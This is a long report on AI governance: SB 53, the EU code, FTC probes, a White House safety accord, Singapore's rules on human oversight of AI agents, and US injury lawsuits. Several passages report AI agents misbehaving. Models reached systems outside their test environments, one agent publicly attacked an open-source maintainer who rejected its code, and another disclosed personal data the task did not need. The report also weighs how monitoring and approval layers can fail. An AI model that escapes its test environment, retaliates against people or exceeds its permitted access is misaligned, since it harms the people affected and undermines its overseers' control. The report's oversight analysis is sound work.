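| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

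Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion promises in its framework that a named safety officer will approve every release. In March 2027 it releases a model without asking the officer, and it states in its report on the model that it followed the framework. In California, this would probably be two violations, one for departing from the framework and one for the false statement. The maximum fine would be $2 million, or 0.1% of the developer's annual revenue. If the developer had promised only "appropriate" review, there might be no violation.

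In the EU, the maximum fine would be $60 million, but the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken one of the Act's own duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Departing from the code is not an offence by itself.

For a company this size, the fine in California may matter less than what an investigation could reveal. Customers, investors and people suing the company could use a finding that it lied about its safety checks.

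### Deception law and the 2026 investigations

The federal ban on deceptive business practices also covers false claims about voluntary safety policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. A company's false claim that it reviews models before release could meet both conditions.

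This route has limits, because a company that openly abandons a policy has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order governing the company's conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

In 2026 the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*; Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony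 from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors. The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of deception so far, and the inquiry may turn out to concern security failures more than broken promises.

California is also formally investigating the Hugging Face incident, which became public in August. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena in that investigation. The office is also monitoring whether the AI industry complies with California law. Even if the hack was not a reportable incident under SB 53, the attorney general could examine whether OpenAI followed its framework and described its safeguards truthfully.

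OpenAI also faces a class action over the incident. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against computer intrusion and cite SB 53 to argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse the company. They cannot seek SB 53's penalties themselves, so the statute can help them only indirectly.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

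On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models had reached systems outside their test environments.

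Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** Its staff test whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
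- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks have long organised risk management in a similar way, and the EU code also separates managing risks from checking the work and overseeing it. The accord is one page plus signatures, much shorter than the code or a company's framework. It requires controls but does not specify what level of risk is too high or when a company must stop.

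This oversight covers the company and its processes, not individual decisions. If a model under test started breaking into another firm's server at 3 a.m., only the first layer could stop it, and the company would probably use software for much of that monitoring. The other three layers could reveal later that the monitoring had failed. That would be useful, since the same weakness might affect thousands of tests, but it wouldn't enable a person to stop the break-in.

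The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

The accord itself contained no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House published the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

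| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have independent directors review compliance |

The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises. By February 2027, journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. Judging the quality of the audits will be harder, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, each company sets its own standards, and there is no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. The commitment to a board review is weaker than the others, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement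 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines do not answer this objection, because they set when the companies must have controls but not how strict those controls must be.

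### Stepping stone or substitute for law

Some signatories present the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters "this is a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei used almost the same words, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks instead treated the matter as settled and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

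California offers the best evidence that voluntary pledges can make legislation easier. Several large developers had published safety frameworks by the time legislators wrote SB 53, so complying with the law required less new work, companies could hardly claim it was impossible, and legislators had examples to look at. The pledges and frameworks probably shaped much of SB 53's content. They are less likely to explain why California legislated at all, because Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which already required written safety protocols, three months before the companies made their promises in Seoul.

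At the federal level, however, Congress has not passed a comparable law more than three years after the 2023 pledges, which were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed some binding duties, did not survive the change of government, though nobody withdrew the pledges. Duball describes the new accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological progress made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus is "elusive".

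The pledges alone don't explain this deadlock, since Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law, for reasons that have little to do with AI companies. But opponents of legislation can cite a signed accord in arguing against it. The pledges could matter more if Congress overrode state AI laws, as some members have already tried to do. Without a federal statute to replace those laws, developers in the United States would answer mainly to their own auditors and boards, and to general laws such as the ban on deception.

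Liu thinks the government could make voluntary commitments more binding without waiting for Congress, because it buys a lot of AI and companies value its contracts for prestige as well as money. An agency could, for instance, refuse to buy models from a developer that has not completed an outside audit. This would reach OpenAI or Google in a way the failed privacy bill could not, though a later administration could drop the condition as easily as this one could adopt it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends that the G7 governments accept AI executives' proposal for common standards, provided that officials and civil society help write the standards and that someone can enforce them.

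Companies continue to sign voluntary pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December 2026, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Developers have now made several overlapping sets of promises, and the state laws may do more than any new pledge to show whether they keep them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of those choices is how closely the state compares a company's conduct with its published framework.

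## Singapore's voluntary frameworks and the oversight of AI agents

Singapore published a general AI framework in January 2019 and has still not made it law, whereas California turned companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties within about two years. Singapore has continued to issue voluntary guidance, most recently on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions such as searching files, sending emails and making payments. It is therefore a useful test of whether voluntary guidance eventually becomes law. Singapore has come closest to binding rules in finance, where the regulator will expect every institution to manage its AI risks from October 2027.

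### Three levels of involvement and a matrix

Singapore's data-protection authority, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), revised the framework after a year. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) has three approaches to human oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop.** The system only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts on them. A doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final decision.
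- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The system acts without human oversight, and nobody can override it. An online shop's software recommends products in this way.
- **Human-over-the-loop.** A person monitors the system, can adjust it while it runs, and can take over if something unexpected happens.

Singapore's framework defines human-in-the-loop more strictly than the EU's 2019 guidelines, which required only that a person be able to intervene. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats human-over-the-loop as another name for human-on-the-loop. Its example, a driver using satellite navigation, fits poorly because the driver picks the route and steers, so nothing happens without a person's action.

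An organisation chooses among the three approaches by estimating how probable and how severe the harm from a decision would be. The PDPC plots probability and severity in a two-by-two matrix but assigns an approach only to the online shop. The doctor's case belongs in the high-severity row, and probably in the high-probability column because an unfamiliar illness is easy to misdiagnose.

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
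|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | No example | Diagnosing an unfamiliar illness: human-in-the-loop |
| **Low severity** | Recommending food, accurate system: human-out-of-the-loop | Recommending food, inaccurate system: human-out-of-the-loop |

The result depends heavily on how the organisation defines harm. The PDPC rates the shop's risk as low because a bad recommendation only fails to meet the customer's needs, and the customer decides what to buy. But the shop sells food, and its software could cause severe harm by recommending a snack containing peanuts to someone with an allergy.

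Organisations can also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. The PDPC notes that a person could not approve each trade in high-speed financial trading. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person be able to take control or the system be able to shut down safely.

Suade Labs, which sells financial reporting software, combines the approaches. It keeps a human in the loop to interpret results but uses human-over-the-loop when tuning the model. DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix and chose human-over-the-loop for its anti-money-laundering model, according to Computer Weekly.

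### Why agents are harder to oversee

The 2020 framework mostly concerns single decisions. An agent takes many linked actions, and a mistake in one can affect all the later ones. For example, an agent that invents an inventory figure may then order far too much stock.

Suppose the lender with 2,000 applications a day replaces its model with an agent that takes 12 actions per application, such as requesting payslips, checking identity and writing to the applicant. At 15 seconds each, approving all 24,000 actions would take 100 hours of work a day. If each action is correct 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 11% of applications, or 227 a day, will contain at least one mistake. However, the approvers will see 99 correct actions for every wrong one, so they will soon expect each action to be correct.

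Removing the approvals altogether also has risks. Manita and Amari describe an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, an open-source project, in February 2026. After a maintainer rejected the code because the project bans autonomous agents, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. No person had approved its contributions beforehand. The agent had also submitted code to another project, SymPy, whose members noted that their policy was based on the assumption that a human was responsible for every contribution.

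### The 2026 framework for agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, so it combines fewer human approvals with limits on what an agent can do.

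Under IMDA's framework, an agent should have only the tools and data it needs for its task. It should have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent, and whoever authorises it should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. IMDA prefers technically blocking an agent's access to a tool over instructing it not to use the tool, since the agent may ignore the instruction.

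Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that helped with applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application did not need. Sometimes it treated all the information it had as required. A person skimming a long form before approving it could easily miss the unnecessary details.

**Checkpoints.** A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment, permanently deleting data or sending a message. Unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work, should also trigger a check. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require approvers to justify their decision in writing.

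Checkpoints save time only if most actions are minor. Every application to the lender ends in a refusal or a payment, neither of which is minor. If staff spent six minutes checking each decision, the checks would again take 200 hours a day.

They work better for Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it:

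| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People only |

Dayos treats everything in the first group as reversible, which may be too optimistic for access requests. The company can withdraw an impostor's access but cannot recover data the impostor has already copied.

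IMDA divides responsibility for AI agents among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users. For example, leaders decide what agents may be used for, while product teams test and monitor them. Contracts should make clear what outside suppliers are responsible for. These measures would identify who has to deal with an insulting blog post published by an agent, but would not stop the agent from publishing it.

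Organisations should check on human overseers by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it by default.

On this point, the voluntary framework is more specific than the EU's AI Act. But IMDA sets no target for override rates, and a low rate may just mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Planting known mistakes among the requests, as suggested earlier for the lender's reviewers, would show more clearly whether reviewers catch them.

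### How often people approve without reviewing

Usage data from the AI company Anthropic suggest that many people stop approving individual steps. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it edits files or runs commands, but users can turn on automatic approval. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. In March it reported that users approved 93% of permission requests.

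Neither figure directly measures how carefully people check. A programmer might turn on automatic approval and read all the code afterwards, and most of the 93% may have deserved approval. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the work it does in response to one instruction), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from human-in-the-loop towards human-over-the-loop, which is reasonable for code they can test and undo but much riskier for payments. The data come from a single product used mostly for programming, so approval habits in a bank or hospital may be quite different.

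### Guidance from companies and NIST

AI companies give advice similar to IMDA's. Anthropic's 2025 guidance on agents emphasises human control before high-stakes decisions. Its Claude Code tool can read files without asking but by default needs permission to change them. OpenAI designed its ChatGPT agent to ask before consequential actions such as purchases and to require active supervision for some tasks, including sending emails.

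Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has similar defaults, according to the case study that IMDA published. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. One approval may therefore cover hundreds of later uses, although the software requires new approval if a command looks suspicious.

Anthropic has argued that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The approval figures support this, but Anthropic also sells agents and benefits if customers can use them with fewer interruptions. IMDA reached a similar conclusion but also recommends regular audits of the remaining approvals.

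In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support voluntary standards. Its early work included requests for comments on how to secure, identify and authorise agents. That month, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a separate profile that extends the four functions of NIST's risk framework to agents. As Manita and Amari explain, organisations that follow the profile must specify in advance what an agent may do by itself. Singapore's framework covers much of the same ground, with more examples from companies.

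### What has become binding

Neither of Singapore's general frameworks has become law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the agent framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An agent that leaks customers' data could therefore cause its operator to breach data-protection law. Singapore has passed some narrow binding rules on AI, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, but these do not require human oversight.

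Financial institutions face more pressure because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk-management systems from October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities by October 2028.

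Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes human oversight of individual systems as one of the draft's life-cycle controls. If the final version keeps the draft's timetable, boards will have to oversee AI risk a year before their institutions must have human oversight of individual systems in place.

The MAS guidelines are still soft law, so breaching them is not an offence in itself. But a breach can affect how risky MAS considers an institution to be, and MAS also inspects and licenses these institutions, so most banks will probably treat the guidelines as close to compulsory. Conventus Law expected the draft to require major compliance work, although it was less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act.

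The PDPC's framework probably did not cause this change. MAS published its own voluntary principles on AI in November 2018, two months before the framework's first edition. MAS took eight years to move from those principles to detailed expectations, which are also not law.

More guidance on agents is likely. MAS plans to consult the industry about agents in 2027, and *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026) names safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for finance.

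### Why Singapore keeps most of it voluntary

Singapore's official reason for keeping its frameworks voluntary is to encourage innovation. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the country's approach as setting guardrails while leaving room for new uses. Fintech News Singapore reports that Gan, who chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said a principles-based approach lets institutions manage risks proportionately as AI evolves.

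Voluntary guidance is also quick to change. IMDA added the advice on override rates and response times four months after launching the agent framework, which would be very fast for a statute. Singapore may also worry that strict rules would drive AI companies to larger markets.

The government has other ways to give its guidance some force:

- **Purchasing.** Under the MAS guidelines, financial institutions are accountable for AI that other companies supply, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A bank therefore has a strong reason to require logs and access controls in its contracts, where they become legally enforceable. The state is a customer too. GovTech, its technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff and barred them from connecting to outside tools. It plans to extend them to contractors,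 with connections only to approved tools.
- **Testing.** AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing scheme, includes a checklist with a heading on human agency and oversight, which the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) reproduces. IMDA also describes a test in which an outside firm used seven accounts to try to get a property company's agents to reveal data that those accounts were not allowed to see.
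- **Regulators' expectations.** MAS published a toolkit in March 2026 that 24 financial and other firms had helped to develop, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority published AI risk management operationalisation handbook supplemented by case studies*. An institution that does much less than these firms may find that hard to justify to its supervisor.

### Can anyone check compliance?

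Critics of such frameworks object that outsiders cannot tell who follows them, and Singapore's general frameworks are open to this criticism. Organisations assess themselves against the 2020 framework, using a guide from the PDPC, and the framework provides for algorithm audits only at a regulator's request. IMDA's case studies describe how companies designed their oversight but not how well it works. Those from Dayos, Tencent and OCBC, a Singaporean bank, include no override rates or response times, although the framework recommends tracking both.

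One reply is that binding rules, including the EU's AI Act, do not reliably prevent rubber-stamping either. Singapore's agent framework at least encourages companies to keep records that would reveal rubber-stamping, including logs of each action, who is responsible for the agent and how quickly people approved its requests. Outside testers can also check some safeguards directly, as they did with the property company's agents.

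The reply is strongest in finance, because MAS can demand an institution's records and question its directors about them. Elsewhere, a business customer can negotiate the right to see a supplier's logs, but a member of the public usually lacks the bargaining power to do so.

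## Voluntary standards as evidence in US injury lawsuits

People can rarely inspect how a company oversees its AI, but they can sue if the system causes harm. In US courts, a voluntary standard can serve as evidence of how a careful company would have behaved, even if no statute mentions the standard. Courts seldom treat this evidence as decisive, and there is little support for the claim that they already judge AI companies by NIST's framework. In a pending case against the insurer UnitedHealth, the surviving claims rest on the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians make its decisions.

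### Negligence, product liability and the tugboat case

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty, fell short of the standard of care and so caused the harm. A product-liability claim instead concerns whether the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if the maker took reasonable care.

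The best-known ruling on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed warnings of a storm. Some tugs carried radios at the time, but this was not the general custom. Judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

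Hurwitz and Lu (2026) explain in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that courts take this case to mean that custom is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. A chatbot company could therefore lose even if none of its competitors had people check conversations about self-harm, as long as the plaintiff showed that a reasonable company would have.

Courts give weight to custom largely because it reflects what an industry has learned over time. AI standards are too new to reflect much experience, so Hurwitz and Lu think they may be less persuasive than established engineering codes. Courts defer more to custom in medical malpractice cases, where they measure doctors against the normal practice of their profession. AI engineers are less likely to receive this deference because they don't belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its own members.

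### What 107 decisions show

Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability" and reviewed the results by hand. They identified 107 decisions that discuss standards in a relevant way, on products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. They then grouped the cases by several features, including the type of claim, who wrote the standard and whether it applied to the defendant. The most useful grouping is by what a party wanted the standard to prove:

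| What the standard was meant to prove | Example | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty | *Syngenta* (2017) | Rejected the argument that the company took on a duty by adopting an industry policy |
| The company was careless or the product defective | *Bhoodai* (2022) | Let the jury consider international standards, but not as an automatic test |
| A safer design was possible | *Sappington* (2008) | Accepted a standard published after the product was made |
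| The industry knew of a risk | *Fillingane* (2002) | Held that a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 |
| The user was at fault | *Whyte* (2003) | Excluded a hammer standard because jurors might think it bound the user |
| The company made false claims | *Herrera* (2023) | Allowed expert opinion that the company advertised compliance without testing for it |
| Punitive damages were or were not justified | *Hernandez* (2015) | Rejected punitive damages because the forklift met the standards |

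In all these uses, compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and noncompliance is "rarely sufficient by itself". Much of the argument happens before the jury hears the evidence. A judge may exclude a standard that would mislead jurors, or an expert who cites a standard without applying it to the facts. In a 2018 case in Kentucky, a court excluded an expert's opinion on warnings because the expert had not applied the cited standard to the facts. An expert who wanted to use NIST's framework against a company would likewise have to explain what the framework required of that company and the system in question.

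Hurwitz and Lu expect human-in-the-loop procedures to come up mainly in negligence cases, because they resemble day-to-day precautions more than features of a product's design. If a hospital had nobody check an AI system's output, a plaintiff could argue that other hospitals do check. The hospital could reply that its system was accurate enough without a check, and the jury would decide.

The sample mixes reported decisions from states with different rules and leaves out disputes that settled before a judge discussed the standard. Hurwitz and Lu consider it too small for econometric analysis. They also don't report how many decisions fall into each category, so "almost never" is their reading of the cases rather than a measured rate.

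They disclose that they used a language model for the central part of the article. After summarising the cases and outlining the text, they gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey and the part on AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft. As one check, he told ChatGPT that there was at least one false citation and asked it to find an example.

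At least one mistake remains in a footnote, which cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", merging the names of two unrelated cases that the article discusses separately. It is unclear whether ChatGPT or a person made this mistake, but it is worth looking up any case before relying on it. The main finding is more reliable because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and standard summaries of US injury law.

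### Strict liability and *Sullivan v. Werner*

States disagree about whether a manufacturer in a strict-liability case may tell the jury that it followed a standard. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a manufacturer may not use such evidence to show that a design was safe under the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits. The court reasoned that "compliance evidence does not prove any characteristic of the product" and that it shifts the jury's attention to how carefully the manufacturer behaved, which is a question for a negligence case.

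Other courts are more flexible. In 2018 California's highest court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to prove the manufacturer had been careful. A federal appeals court let a jury hear that a bicycle helmet met a federal safety regulation. According to Fryc, a minority of states exclude industry standards.

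Pennsylvania's reasoning would be a particular problem for a developer that relies on NIST's framework. The framework describes how an organisation should manage risk, so following it is evidence about the developer's conduct and only indirectly about the model. A test result showing how often the model gives dangerous advice would be much closer to the evidence the Pennsylvania court wants juries to consider.

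Courts have also not settled whether an AI system is a product. A developer can argue that a chatbot is a service because it runs on the developer's servers and changes every few weeks. If a court agrees, product-liability law might not apply. The injured person would then probably need to prove negligence, and evidence about standards would be easier to admit.

### Why following the law may not be enough

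Binding rules carry more weight than voluntary ones in a negligence case, but mostly when used against the defendant. Breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness by itself if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. The classic example is driving at night without headlights. Obeying a statute does not prove that the defendant was careful, because the law sets only a minimum. Someone who drives at the speed limit in thick fog may still be negligent.

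Legislatures can give compliance more legal weight. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Michigan statute, applied by a court in 2003, that protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability with few exceptions. Texas law presumes a carmaker is not liable if its design met federal safety standards, but an injured person can rebut that presumption by showing a standard was inadequate. Federal law may also block a claim entirely. In 2000 the US Supreme Court rejected a suit that would have interfered with a federal car-safety rule.

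An AI company therefore needs a specific law to protect it, and a general reference to NIST in a statute might not be enough. The product-liability bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would offer such protection. The EU's presumption of conformity concerns compliance with the AI Act, and its effect on a damages claim would depend on each member state's law.

### Do courts already use NIST's framework?

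Fryc writes that courts are "already using" frameworks like NIST's to define the standard of care, even where no statute requires it. The two negligence rulings cited in the post are too old to support this claim, as noted earlier, and the four on product defects and punitive damages also predate NIST's framework. The only recent ruling cited is from 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI, and Fryc uses it only to show that people harmed by chatbots are bringing product-liability claims.

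Later in the post, Fryc makes the weaker claim that courts "can" use such frameworks. That is correct, since ordinary rules of evidence would let a judge admit NIST's framework if it were relevant. But Fryc also writes that following such standards can decide most strict-liability cases about AI. This conflicts with the finding that compliance is almost never conclusive, and Pennsylvania courts would not admit evidence of compliance in a design-defect case.

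*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on the most advanced AI models, similarly claims in its summary that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through injury law, though the next sentence uses the more cautious phrase "potential legal weight". The paper argues that US courts ask what was reasonable and not just what was common, citing the 1932 tugboat case. But that case shows only that a court can demand more than an industry's usual practice. The judge did not enforce a voluntary standard against the tugs' owners.

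Hurwitz and Lu think the use of NIST's framework in lawsuits is likely to develop as more governments and trade associations adopt it. They write that courts have adopted few of the new AI standards so far. Neither they nor Fryc names a ruling in which a court relied on the framework to decide whether an AI company had been careful. The framework is therefore best seen as evidence that a court could admit rather than a standard that courts already apply.

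### A company's own policies

When outside standards are vague, a company's own rules may be the most specific evidence available. In a 2022 case against a Michigan power company, a federal court treated the company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive in judging whether it had been careful. A company can cite its policy to show that it took a risk seriously, but the injured person can also cite it if staff ignored it and made an accident more likely.

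Some plaintiffs go further and argue that a company created a new legal duty by announcing a policy. They usually have to show that someone relied on the announcement or that the company's conduct increased the risk, which is hard to do with a general promise to develop AI responsibly. A specific promise that a nurse will read every message is much more useful to a plaintiff, because a patient relying on that promise may decide not to call a doctor.

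Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns companies that plaintiffs may present their ambitious public statements as self-imposed duties. She advises companies to adopt realistic policies and be able to prove that staff follow them. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about detailed records, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good documentation can reduce a company's liability. Both views can be right, because records help a company if it did what it promised and hurt it otherwise.

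A company could try to avoid the problem by promising nothing, but it would still have to act reasonably and would have little to show a jury after an accident.

### UnitedHealth's promise that physicians decide

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth depends on what the company told its customers. The plaintiffs bought Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal health insurance programme for older people. They or their relatives needed care after a serious illness or injury, and UnitedHealth refused to pay for it. The plaintiffs blame the refusals on nH Predict, an AI tool that estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing them with similar patients.

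The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of physicians' judgment, and that employees had to follow the tool's estimates or risk losing their jobs. They also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure does not mean that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum describes nH Predict as a tool for supporting care and says that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

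The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and made seven claims. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them because federal Medicare law overrides them. One of the five alleged that the company had handled insurance claims in bad faith. The court would have had to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and Medicare rules already regulate how insurers make coverage decisions.

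The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told customers in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care, without mentioning AI. The court could compare this promise with what the company did without deciding what a reasonable insurer would do. The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he did not decide whether the company had broken its promise or how much human involvement the promise required.

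In March 2025, UnitedHealth Group argued in its *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that its wording merely follows a Medicare regulation, which requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a refusal based on medical necessity. The company said federal law should therefore override the contract claims too. If courts accepted this argument, a company's promise of human review would be harder to enforce when it repeated a legal duty than when it went beyond one. The contract claims have continued despite this objection.

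A year later, the plaintiffs won access to much of the evidence they need. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) followed a hearing in February over which documents the company had to hand over. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* lists what the company must produce, including:

- its policies and staff training on these insurance claims;
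- documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict;
- performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who worked on the claims;
- material on its internal AI review board, including who sat on it.

Some of the documents go back to January 2017 because the court wanted a baseline from before July 2019, when the company first used the tool. The court cited a US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind the tool. A higher refusal rate does not prove that software made the decisions. The pay data and performance reviews may be better evidence, because they could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the tool.

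The case has not reached trial. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class of customers and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September a judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

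According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the amendment adds a filed-rate defence, which can block a claim that customers overpaid if a regulator approved the price. The plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for their insurance because the company did not provide what it had promised. The defence could therefore limit what they recover even if they prove that software replaced the physicians. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, writes that the main developments so far are that the contract claims survived and internal documents were released.

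Other insurers, including Humana and Cigna, face similar lawsuits, listed on the *award damages to plaintiffs* page of Georgetown Law's health-care litigation tracker.

### The Character.AI and Tesla cases

The best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended without a ruling on oversight. It concerned the death of a minor who had formed a relationship with an AI companion. The plaintiff argued that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had failed to build in protections. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to treat everything the chatbot produced as protected speech, and it let the main claims go ahead. In January 2026 news outlets reported that the parties had agreed to settle this case and several related ones on undisclosed terms, which still needed court approval.

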